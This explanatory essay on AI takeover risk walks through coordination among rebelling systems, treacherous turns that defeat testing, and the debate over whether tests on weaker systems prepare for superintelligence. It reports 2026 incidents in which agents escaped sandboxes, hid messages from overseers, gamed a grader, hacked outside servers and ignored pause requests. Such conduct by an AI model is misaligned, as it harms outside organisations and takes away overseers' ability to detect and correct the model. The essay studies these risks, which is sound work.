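Most stories of AI takeover involve a unilateral advantage. Carlsmith thought people could plausibly avoid ever giving one system that much power, and should try to. But running many copies of a system doesn't necessarily avoid this, because he counted copies as one agent if they shared a common origin and worked toward the same outcome in the world. A million copies of one model might therefore be a single agent, even if they worked for a million different employers.

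In many countries the army already has a coordination advantage, because it could overthrow the government if enough soldiers agreed, though no general could do it alone. Carlsmith suggested asking why this doesn't worry people more. One reason may be that most soldiers don't want a coup, which resembles alignment. Another is that plotters struggle to find out whom they can trust. People could try to make plotting equally hard for AI systems by monitoring their communication, though Carlsmith doubted that this would work with highly superintelligent ones.

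In a short-term correlation, the systems don't have to communicate to rebel together. Suppose there are five systems, and people lose control only if all five rebel in the same month. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of rebelling in any given month, the chance that all five do is one in ten billion. But a war or natural disaster might weaken people enough to tempt every system at once. If each then had a 50 percent chance of rebelling, the chance that all five would is about 3 percent.

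One rebellion could also set off others. Suppose a single rebel has a 10 percent chance of winning, two have 25 percent, three have 50 percent, four have 80 percent and five have 95 percent. The table below shows how good the odds must be before each system joins.

| System | Joins if the chance of winning is above | Chance of winning if it joins those before it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 25% |
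| C | 40% | 50% |
| D | 70% | 80% |
| E | 90% | 95% |

System A rebels alone, which makes it worthwhile for B to join, then C, and so on until all five have rebelled. If A had needed odds above 15 percent, none would have rebelled. The other four systems are the same in both cases, so someone who studied them separately could not tell which outcome to expect. In Carlsmith's account, other systems might join a visible rebellion because they hope to share in the victory or expect people to tighten control after defeating the first rebel.

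In a long-term correlation, the speed of repair matters most. Suppose a system escapes human control every six months. If people need a month to regain control each time, there are usually no escaped systems. If they need three years, there will be six at once on average, even if the systems never help each other. This kind of advantage is easier to prevent than the short-term kind because people have more time. But if they don't prevent it, it is more dangerous, because the systems can rebel years apart and still win.

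### Using machines to check a machine

The AI critics and monitors Drexler proposed could prevent a unilateral advantage but create a coordination advantage. Carlsmith argued that at some point people may be able to restrain a powerful system only with the help of other powerful systems. For example, stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender. The restraining systems would then together hold much of the world's power.

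Suppose the stronger side always wins, and that people have 10 units of power and one system has 30. If the system tries to take over, it wins. Now suppose people add three more systems, each with 30 units. The results are as follows.

| Systems that rebel | Their power | Power of the other systems and people | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 100 | People |
| Two | 60 | 70 | People |
| Three | 90 | 40 | The rebels |
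| Four | 120 | 10 | The rebels |

The extra systems have made people safer, because a takeover now requires three hostile systems. If each of the four has an independent 10 percent chance of being hostile, the chance that at least three are hostile is about 0.4 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single system. But if all four learned their goals from the same training method, they might all be hostile or all be friendly, and the risk would still be 10 percent. People would also have become more dependent on AI, since on their own they are now much weaker than the systems together.

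Carlsmith saw ways to limit this exchange of one danger for another. AI tools that don't pursue goals, or ordinary software that people can verify, could do some of the checking. If defense is easier than attack in some area, people may need less help there. The checking systems might also have enough power to take over but no way to coordinate. Even so, he thought some group of AI systems would probably have a coordination advantage eventually if development continued unabated.

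### A hundred critical tries

More critical tries would follow a successful first one, because companies would keep building systems that could take over. In the same 2022 essay, Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The leader can't limit the number of tries just by stopping.

If a hundred independent systems could each take over alone, and each has a 99 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 37 percent. If each has a 99.9 percent chance, it rises to about 90 percent.

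| Chance that each system is safe | 10 systems | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If there are ten times as many systems, each must be ten times safer to keep the total risk the same. This is a demanding standard, but airlines have met a similar one. They run tens of millions of flights a year, so a risk of one crash per thousand flights would be intolerable.

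However, the systems are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar training methods and data, and may use one model to help train the next, so several systems could have the same flaw. Shared flaws make disaster less likely in some situations and more likely in others. Suppose each of 100 systems has a 1 percent chance of being hostile. The next table compares independent systems with systems that are either all hostile or all friendly.

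| Hostile systems needed for disaster | Risk if they are independent | Risk if all are the same |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 1% |
| Ten | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |

If one hostile AI system could win alone, similarity between systems helps, because a hundred identical systems are no more likely to include a hostile one than a single system is to be hostile. If ten systems would have to rebel together, similarity removes nearly all the protection of having many. So people who hope that rival systems will restrain each other should want them to be as different as possible. But different designs also give people more chances to make a mistake, which is dangerous if any one system could win alone.

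The risk may also change from one try to the next. Christiano argued that aligned systems could help with alignment research, provide convincing evidence of the danger, and use up opportunities that a hostile system might otherwise exploit to grow. If the first system had a 1 percent chance of being hostile and each success halved the risk for the next, the chance that all 100 systems were safe would be about 98 percent. But later systems will be more capable and so harder for people to check, and some will come from developers less careful than the first.

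## 2025–2026: whether tests on weaker systems can prepare for the one that counts

In 2022 Christiano accepted that people would face a first critical try, but expected them to learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. Whether they could learn *enough* became a prominent question in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, written for the general public, calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

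### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods, Before and After. In the first, no AI can kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. In the second, an AI could kill everyone if it tried, so it must never try. Researchers have to align the system Before, while they can survive their mistakes, and the alignment must still hold After. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with ordinary dangerous research, in which some pioneers die but their colleagues carry on, whereas a failed superintelligence would kill the colleagues too.

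In *A Closer Look at Before And After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. To see whether he would abuse his power, you first make him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but you learn little from this, because the townspeople were watching him and could have beaten him up and refused him the job. He also could not have ordered the army to intimidate parliament.

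Researchers might do better with an AI than with Bob, because they could try to read its mind or trick it into believing its chance had come. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the AI thinks, and nobody can test that theory in the real situation without taking the real risk. The theory would also have to predict how the AI might change, including how any more capable successor it designs will differ from the system researchers studied.

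People sometimes rely on a theory where nobody has tested it. Engineers used Newton's laws to send three astronauts around the moon in 1968, although no one had made the trip before. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that engineers occasionally succeed on the first attempt when they have a solid understanding of what they are doing. They think AI researchers have no such understanding. Their case for a halt therefore rests on the present state of the science as well as on the gap between Before and After.

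### Two space probes and a line of forts

On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In it he used three disasters to explain what he meant by "only one shot". He was frustrated that people kept taking the phrase to mean that nobody can learn anything beforehand, or that a superintelligence would win in an instant.

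Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers had built it to receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, when its battery was wearing out, they sent an update to keep the battery from running down too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive an update to correct the mistake. The engineers tried to guess where the antenna was pointing, but never regained contact.

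Yudkowsky argues that having a way to repair the probe does not change the fact that it is out of reach, just as wings keep an airplane up without removing its weight. Similarly, developers who plan to correct a superintelligence by retraining it are safe only as long as the retraining works.

AI developers have some advantages over the Viking team. They can walk into the building where the machine is, keep a copy of the old version and try each update on a duplicate first. But unlike the lander, which had no reason to lose its antenna, a machine with the wrong goals could have a reason to break the means of correcting it, and might look for an update that would do so.

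Viking 1 is also an awkward example for a pessimist. It was the first American spacecraft to land on Mars, it succeeded at the first attempt, and it worked for more than six years although NASA had planned for 90 days. Yudkowsky explains such successes by saying that good engineers only attempt things that established science implies should work, and then do the very hard job of making them work in practice. He compares building a safe superintelligence to making a contagious virus that stops people aging. An aerospace engineer asked to make that virus with the same careful methods would refuse, he says, because nobody has a good enough theory of what it would look like.

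NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. In Yudkowsky's account, the most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted.

NASA had learned from earlier probes and tested this one on the ground. Its engineers knew the relevant laws of physics and had spent years thinking about what could go wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that the mission would have failed sooner without this work. But no test chamber on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness, so the flight was the first full test. He argues that AI researchers are worse off, because they understand their systems far less well than NASA understood valves and vapors.

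But three failures chosen to illustrate a point can't show how often first attempts fail. One of Yudkowsky's readers, a former aerospace engineer, offered figures for cubesats, which are small, cheap satellites that students often build. Until about 2009, roughly half never made contact after launch or stopped working within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20 percent. The reader thought this was mostly because a few serious companies launched many identical satellites, and other builders could buy parts that had already flown. So experience carried over well when a new satellite was largely a copy of old ones. A new AI model is somewhere between a copy and an entirely new design, since its developers reuse many of their methods but change several things at once.

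The third disaster is the fall of France. In 1929 the French began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would have held easily in the First World War. They left gaps, including one at the Ardennes, because they expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the forest. That would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than the French had planned for, and France fell within weeks.

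Yudkowsky uses this case against several hopes about AI. The French had learned from experience, but some of what they learned was wrong. They survived many small fights, but a country can lose individual soldiers and still have only one chance at the war, just as a shoe company can make dozens of bad prototypes but usually goes out of business only once. The Germans arrived one battalion after another, but the French still had no time to watch the first battalion leave the forest, learn from it and rebuild their defenses.

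This is the closest of the three cases to a hostile AI because, unlike with the space probes, an opponent studied the French plans and looked for the weak point. But a reader objected that the forts were meant to push the Germans into Belgium, where the French army could meet them in one decisive battle. The forts did that job, and then the army lost the battle. France later got its country back because it had allies overseas who could return in 1944, whereas humanity as a whole has no such allies.

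Another reader pointed out that Germany also had only one shot, and its plan worked. In a war between equals, each side starts with about an even chance, so we can't conclude that a side will lose just because it has only one attempt. An AI attempting a takeover might also have one shot, if people would shut it down after a failure. But it could try again if nobody noticed the failure, whereas people who had permanently lost control could not.

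Yudkowsky mentions in passing that French commanders ignored war games in which a German attack through the Ardennes looked possible. The war games had given them some of the information they needed. This suggests a different danger from the one Mars Observer illustrates, which is that a test can reveal a fatal weakness but doesn't help if the people in charge don't act on it.

### Ten dollars and a billion

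Yudkowsky also compares testing an AI with choosing someone to look after a billion dollars. Lending a candidate ten dollars first won't show whether he can be trusted, because a thief can work out that ten dollars is not worth stealing and give it back, as an honest person would.

Some made-up numbers show how much the thief's patience matters. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a system is misaligned. An aligned system passes every test, while a misaligned one has a 1 percent chance of failing each test. After *n* passes in a row, the chance that the system is misaligned is

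0.2 × 0.99^*n* / (0.2 × 0.99^*n* + 0.8).

After 500 passes, the chance falls from 20 percent to about 0.2 percent. But if a misaligned system behaves well whenever it is too weak to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, it never fails a test. The 0.99 in the formula becomes 1, and the chance stays at 20 percent however many tests the system passes.

Researchers don't know which kind of misaligned system they would face. In the next table, some misaligned systems wait and always pass, and the rest have a 1 percent chance of failing each test.

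| Share of misaligned systems that wait | Chance of misalignment after 500 passes | Lowest it can go with more tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% | 11% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

Five hundred tests catch nearly all the impatient systems, so more tests of the same kind make little difference. If one misaligned system in ten would wait, the risk can't fall below about 2.4 percent. That is much lower than 20 percent, but still far too high for something that could kill everyone.

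A lender with $1 billion can test a manager's honesty with more than $10. Suppose a dishonest manager would steal only if he could take at least $1 million, enough to disappear and start a new life. Lending him $10 or $1,000 would not reveal his dishonesty. But if the lender entrusted him with $2 million and he ran off with it, she would know he was dishonest and still have $998 million.

For an AI, the equivalent would be an opportunity that tempts a misaligned system to act but doesn't let it cause a disaster. Researchers could try to create one by making the system overestimate its chances. Boaz Barak posted a critical review of the book in 2025, and a reader worked through an example in the discussion. In the example, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try as soon as it believes the chance has reached 23 percent. If its developers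 can make it overestimate by five points, it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. They learn that it is hostile five days earlier, but run an 18 percent risk of disaster.

The test becomes safer if the developers are better at fooling the AI. If they could make it overestimate its chances by 20 points, it would make its attempt on day 3, with a real chance of 3 percent. A more patient AI would make the test more dangerous. If it waited until it was 99 percent sure and was overestimating by five points, its real chance would be 94 percent. As the reader noted, nobody knows where the threshold would be, or even whether an AI would decide this way.

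People do trust fund managers with billions of dollars, but not because they repaid a few small loans. A pension fund keeps its assets with a separate bank, hires auditors and can take a dishonest manager to court. These precautions limit what a manager can do whether or not he is honest, so they are a form of capability control. They also depend on courts and police who are much stronger than he is.

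### Many shots, and missing them all

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak (2025), a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares draw too sharp a line in their book between weak AI and superintelligence. He thinks the evidence so far shows capabilities growing continuously, though exponentially. He also expects no single moment at which AI becomes superhuman, because different skills pass the human level at different times.

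Barak concluded that if AI improves gradually, the people who use it also become better at defending themselves and at research on control. Developers can learn from each generation of systems, especially once customers are using it. And because the systems would not suddenly turn from helpful to catastrophically dangerous, people should see accidents of increasing size long before one that could kill everyone.

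He applied the same reasoning to Bob. In practice there would be many generations of Bobs. The first would do the work of an intern, and later ones would manage teams, then run a town, then a province. For the book's scenario to come true, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly, even while it was still making mistakes at its other tasks, until people made the Bobs dictators of the world. Barak thought this logically possible but highly unlikely.

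Barak also wrote that AI will not be safe by default, and that people might explain away the failures they see. In that case, he said, they would have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than a single shot that missed. He agreed that once AI systems run much of the world's infrastructure, they could cause an extinction-level disaster if they all suddenly acted maliciously together.

Yudkowsky answered in the discussion that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." In his view, even if progress is gradual, people have to rely at some point on what they learned while mistakes were survivable. Barak replied that there are many intermediate points between a failure that leaks someone's private data and one that kills everybody. He argued that researchers could see which methods kept working from one generation of systems to the next,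 and he did not believe that a method would work one day and completely fail after the next large training run.

Whether tests on systems of intermediate capability help depends on when systems learn to hide their hostility. Ryan Greenblatt described a hard case in which hostile systems can reliably avoid detection once they reach capability level X, and can take over at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study hostile systems only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they could study might also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that were bad at hiding.

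If systems instead become strong enough to do serious damage before they can hide reliably, Barak's optimism is much more reasonable. His observation that Bob would be making mistakes at his other work supports this. But skills need not develop together, as Barak said of current AI. A system might learn to recognize tests long before it learns to run a business.

Barak agreed with Greenblatt that scheming and cooperation between hostile systems are among the hardest things to study, but he still thought current and future models could teach researchers something useful about them. He had co-written a paper that reported some tendency to scheme in existing models. This counts against the idea that every misaligned system hides perfectly from the start, though it can't show how many other misaligned systems hid successfully.

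Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Barak that he also expected fairly continuous progress, but thought it would be too fast for people to get much practice. He would be more hopeful if he expected AI systems to repeatedly take over their developers' data centers, or talk company leaders into trusting them, and then get caught before any system could take over for good.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

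Clara Collier had criticized the book on similar grounds. Her review in the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible* (2025), interpreted Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that an AI's values would become warped beyond recognition during "FOOM", slang for extremely rapid self-improvement. In response to *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), she agreed in the comments that "FOOM" had been inaccurate, but maintained that the book's story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with human-level breadth and the systems before it.

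Collier is right about the book's story, in which an AI called Sable develops its own goals while working on hard math problems during one very large run. But the division into Before and After doesn't require a jump, because a system that improves gradually can also cross the threshold, just as a growing child eventually reaches a door handle.

Gradual progress, without a sudden jump, could improve the odds a great deal, provided that a problem at one step shows up before people take the next. Suppose a system goes from safe testing to full power in ten small steps, and its good behavior has a 99 percent chance of surviving each one. The chance that it survives all ten is about 90 percent. With one large leap, the chance might be only 50 percent, and nobody would have time to correct the system on the way.

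Tests on weaker systems may not reveal the danger. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of someone who worries that a large nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, so he tests a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one two-tenths as powerful, and so on. Unless the smaller explosions give some sign of what is coming, increasing the power slowly only delays the disaster. People who rely on gradual progress therefore have to explain why a weak misaligned system would show signs of its misalignment.

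### Whether anything could prove the pessimists wrong

The title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, raises a different objection. A theory is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. 80,000 Hours, in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, includes the essay in a reading list on the book. Barak had similarly called the book's view "anti empirical". Any evidence that alignment is working would come from Before, so Yudkowsky and Soares could always answer that it might not hold After.

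The last row of the table above shows the case that worries the critics, in which every misaligned system would pass every test and researchers would learn nothing from a pass. But this case doesn't support the claim that disaster is nearly certain. The risk stays at 20 percent only because the example started there. Someone who started at 95 percent would stay at 95 percent, and would need some other argument for starting so high.

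A danger can be real even if people can't test for it in advance. If a stranger offers you a glass of liquid that is either water or a tasteless poison, you can't safely find out which by sipping it. It makes more sense to check another way, such as by sending a sample to a laboratory.

Barak asked what evidence from current systems would change the pessimists' minds. A reader suggested either a failure rate close to zero when developers test current models for things like lying or deleting someone's files, or a complete understanding of the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. The reader said that either would change their expectations, though probably not their overall view. Kokotajlo placed much of his remaining hope in research on the inner workings of models, because it could let researchers detect a hostile system before it acted, so that the failure would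 not be fatal.

The pessimists' view also has testable implications for the near future. If misaligned systems hide their misalignment well as soon as they can recognize a test, researchers should see fewer failures in obvious tests than in realistic ones, and the difference should grow as models become more capable. It would be evidence against the pessimists if models behaved equally well in both and researchers could confirm, by examining the models' internal workings, that the models had not recognized the realistic tests as tests.

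### Insufficient or irrelevant

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, was disappointed by the book's arguments and published a short critical review. He takes the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and has put it between 1 and 40 percent. But he thinks many measures would each help a little, including technical research, regulation and ways of slowing down AI when it begins to improve itself. He worries that readers will conclude that only a worldwide halt could make a difference, and so neglect these measures.

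Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky and Soares believe work on current AI is insufficient. He said critics often misstate the book's position as being that such work is irrelevant because current AI is so unlike a superintelligence. MacAskill answered that this makes their confidence harder to understand. He asked how they can be so sure that all the work together will fall short if current work helps to some extent and future AI may help with more of it.

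Bensinger and MacAskill both have a point. Tests on weaker systems are relevant to controlling a superintelligence, but we can't tell whether they are sufficient until we know how different a superintelligence would be. Bensinger can reasonably say that the tests may be insufficient, and MacAskill can reasonably ask how anyone knows this when nobody has measured the difference. But if failure would be fatal, the people who want to build a superintelligence should be the ones to measure it.

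Lawfare's review of the book also found its central thesis unproven. According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. What happens in that period will determine how much chance people have to prepare.

### How much carries over

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, readers argued about whether his earlier critics had misrepresented him. Christiano and others had stressed that people learn about alignment from experiments, but Yudkowsky's question was whether they learn enough. One reader compared the dispute to a painter asking whether she will sell enough pictures to pay this month's rent. Telling her that selling pictures is an important source of income does not answer her question.

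Greenblatt accepted the distinction but argued that if the question is how much people can learn, the disagreement is quantitative, and he saw nothing in the essay that would settle it. Sam Marks, whose comment on Christiano's 2022 reply had become part of the argument, agreed. He accepted that there will be critical tries, but thought that work with weaker systems can substantially change the chance of catastrophe and that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the best reasons for thinking so.

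By this stage, most people on both sides accepted that AI will probably become able to take over the world, that people could not recover from a successful takeover, and that tests on weaker systems are useful but can't reproduce the final conditions exactly. Their disagreement was over how likely a system that has passed every test Before is to turn against people After.

This chance has to be very small for people to be safe, because every generation of AI that could take over adds to the total risk.

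Yudkowsky and Soares have two reasons for thinking there is a high chance that a system will turn on people. It may already be hostile and waiting for an opportunity, or it may turn without ever having planned to. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that training can make a system act friendly in situations like those in its training without making it deeply friendly, just as training a program to predict what birds will do doesn't make it a bird. Once the system is more capable and has invented new technology, it will have options that its training never covered, and its friendliness may not extend to them.

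Buck Shlegeris, another researcher on controlling untrusted AI, gave a simple counterexample. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia too, because the differences in conditions don't affect how it works. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he recommended the book to general readers as an explanation of the basic danger, but said that it left crucial counterarguments unanswered and had not persuaded him of its thesis.

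Yudkowsky replies that the move from safe tests to real superintelligence is obviously a bigger change than sending Mars Observer from a test chamber into space. He is probably right about the size, but the risk depends on which conditions change, not on how large the change is. A clock carried from London to Sydney will still keep good time, but a lighted candle carried into the next room may blow up the house if there is a gas leak there.

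Whether tests on weaker systems carry over to a powerful AI depends on whether the added power affects what people are relying on. They would be relying on the AI's choice not to take over, and the added power makes taking over possible. That is a good reason not to treat the move to a powerful AI as an ordinary change of setting. But if the system has no wish to take over, the new opportunity makes no difference, just as an honest cashier won't steal from a safe even if it is left open.

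Viking 1 shows that a channel for repairs can break, and Mars Observer shows that careful tests can miss a fault, but we can't infer from any of the three disasters how often a well-tested AI would turn on its makers. People can influence three things that, Marks suggested, partly determine the answer: how much time they have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar those systems are to the later ones.

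Kokotajlo estimated that developers would have about a two-thirds chance of success if there were only one critical try and their only problem were the usual overoptimism. He expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If two independent tries with those odds both had to succeed, the chance of at least one failure would be about 56 percent. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and competition between companies, he put the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if developers go on as planned. He did not use a formal method to reach these figures. His estimate of the overall danger was lower, because governments might agree on rules that change the plan.

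He also described two ways to improve the odds. People could make a critical try less new by testing systems in situations that closely resemble the real one, without letting them recognize the test. They could also add monitoring and backup safeguards so that a failure would not be final. Both take time, and Kokotajlo doubted that companies would slow down to do them while their rivals pressed ahead. In several war games at the AI Futures Project, the fictional AI systems warned their chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down, but the executives overruled them because a competitor was close behind.

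## 2025–2026: what real containment failures showed about noticing and repairing

Kokotajlo had told Barak that he would be more hopeful if AI systems repeatedly took over their developers' data centers and got caught. In July 2026 something like this happened on a small scale. AI agents escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI, broke into another company's servers and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and none of these was close to superintelligent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

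### How long it took to notice

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to see how much its models could do, but it meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Earlier, during training, an agent had left a message where others could read it on 12 May, and one had reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not know that the agents had built a message board.

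That response began on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked out an internal service. OpenAI closed a known way in and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages before anyone had understood them. By 8 July the tests were running again, and the agents had restored their message board and internet access. From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the next day its staff traced the attack to their own models.

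Hugging Face had noticed sooner. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any day between May and July. Like the owner of Wiener's bottling plant, it had a working switch but did not know it was time to use it. The agents' speed made this worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend, an average of about one every ten seconds. OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began. At the same rate, there would have been nearly 80,000 events in that time.

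### Other breaches, and the delay in finding them

After the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own systems and found that its models had broken into three outside organizations during evaluations dating back to April, according to DT Next's *Loss of control*. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that even Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body meant to guard against such threats, accidentally launched an attack while testing a model.

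By October, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites Axios for this figure and mentions a break-in at an Australian government Medicare portal. Agents entered the portal on 18 June, but the breach came to light only in August.

| What happened | When | When people noticed | What they did |
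|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during evaluations | From April | By 30 July, in a review | Disclosed the breaches, and later paused some tests and training |
| OpenAI's agents sent each other messages and reached the internet | From May | Late May, but the security response began on 5 July | Rebuilt the service, which the agents got around by 8 July |
| Agents entered a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Investigated |
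| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Stopped the attack, locked away the main model and delayed training |
| An OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training | 20 September | By 25 September | Stopped the training run and paused other work |

People seem to have become much quicker at noticing containment failures. The earliest Anthropic breach took at least three months to come to light and the Medicare breach at least six weeks, but OpenAI had reported the September incident within five days. Some of this improvement would appear even if nobody had become faster, because a breach that takes three months to discover can't be on a list compiled one month after it happened. The recent entries are therefore bound to be ones that people found quickly. Anthropic found its breaches after an accident at a competitor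 gave it a reason to look, and nobody knows how many breaches are still undiscovered.

### Why the agents broke out

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader also checked how they reached it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra days of hacking did not raise their scores.

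OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given the agents the goal of gaining access to as many computers as possible. Instrumental convergence, which Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for in theory, has now appeared in a real system, at least in a limited form. OpenAI's training contributed to this, because complex cheating became more common in one of the training runs behind the main model and the training then reinforced it.

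The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for telling this story in human terms, with civilizations of agents, a conspiracy, and agents that sacrificed themselves. She argues that this language distracts from the people at OpenAI, who had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. She is right that the agents' written reasoning is no evidence that they felt anything, but they still carried out a plan over several days, which doesn't require feelings.

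The incident involved more than 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of which went on to hack Hugging Face. Drexler had warned that similar AI systems collude more readily, and most of the agents driving the attack ran the same model. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI believes the unauthorized messages grew out of training in which it taught agents to work in teams. But agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

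Hindustan Times distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which attacked knowing full well what they were doing, from an Anthropic model that mistook its own attack for part of a simulation. The Anthropic case shows a drawback of traps such as Bostrom's fake internet connection. A machine that has learned to expect fakes may treat a real company's servers as part of an exercise, even if it has no wish to escape. Developers who use such traps therefore need a machine that behaves well even when it believes nothing is at stake.

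### Pauses and a shelved release

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it easily corrected the model that led the attack. It deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

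Despite these measures, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions again on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India, it had also paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Three days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

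The shelved release is the most encouraging of these corrections because OpenAI found the fault before any customer had the model. It is also evidence against the outcome of the AI Futures Project's war games, in which chief executives overruled every such warning because a competitor was close behind. OpenAI also had close competitors but still gave up the release. However, canceling a release mainly protects customers. The model that led the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did its damage from inside the company. The September pause addressed that danger better because it also covered internal work.

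All these pauses were voluntary. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered them to. OpenAI already had that ability in July but did not know that something was wrong. The bill does less to address this problem, since developers would have to report only certain events outside structured testing, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

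### Whether a machine could talk its way out

None of these agents needed a person to let them out. The AI-box experiment had suggested that a machine might also escape by persuading its gatekeeper, but its five games could not show how persuasive a machine is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They first published the paper in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and later retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

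In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

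Most groups of human persuaders had good reason to try hard because they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policy statements and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Most of these debaters later returned for coaching, where they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | How much further the AI moved it |
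|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

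The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

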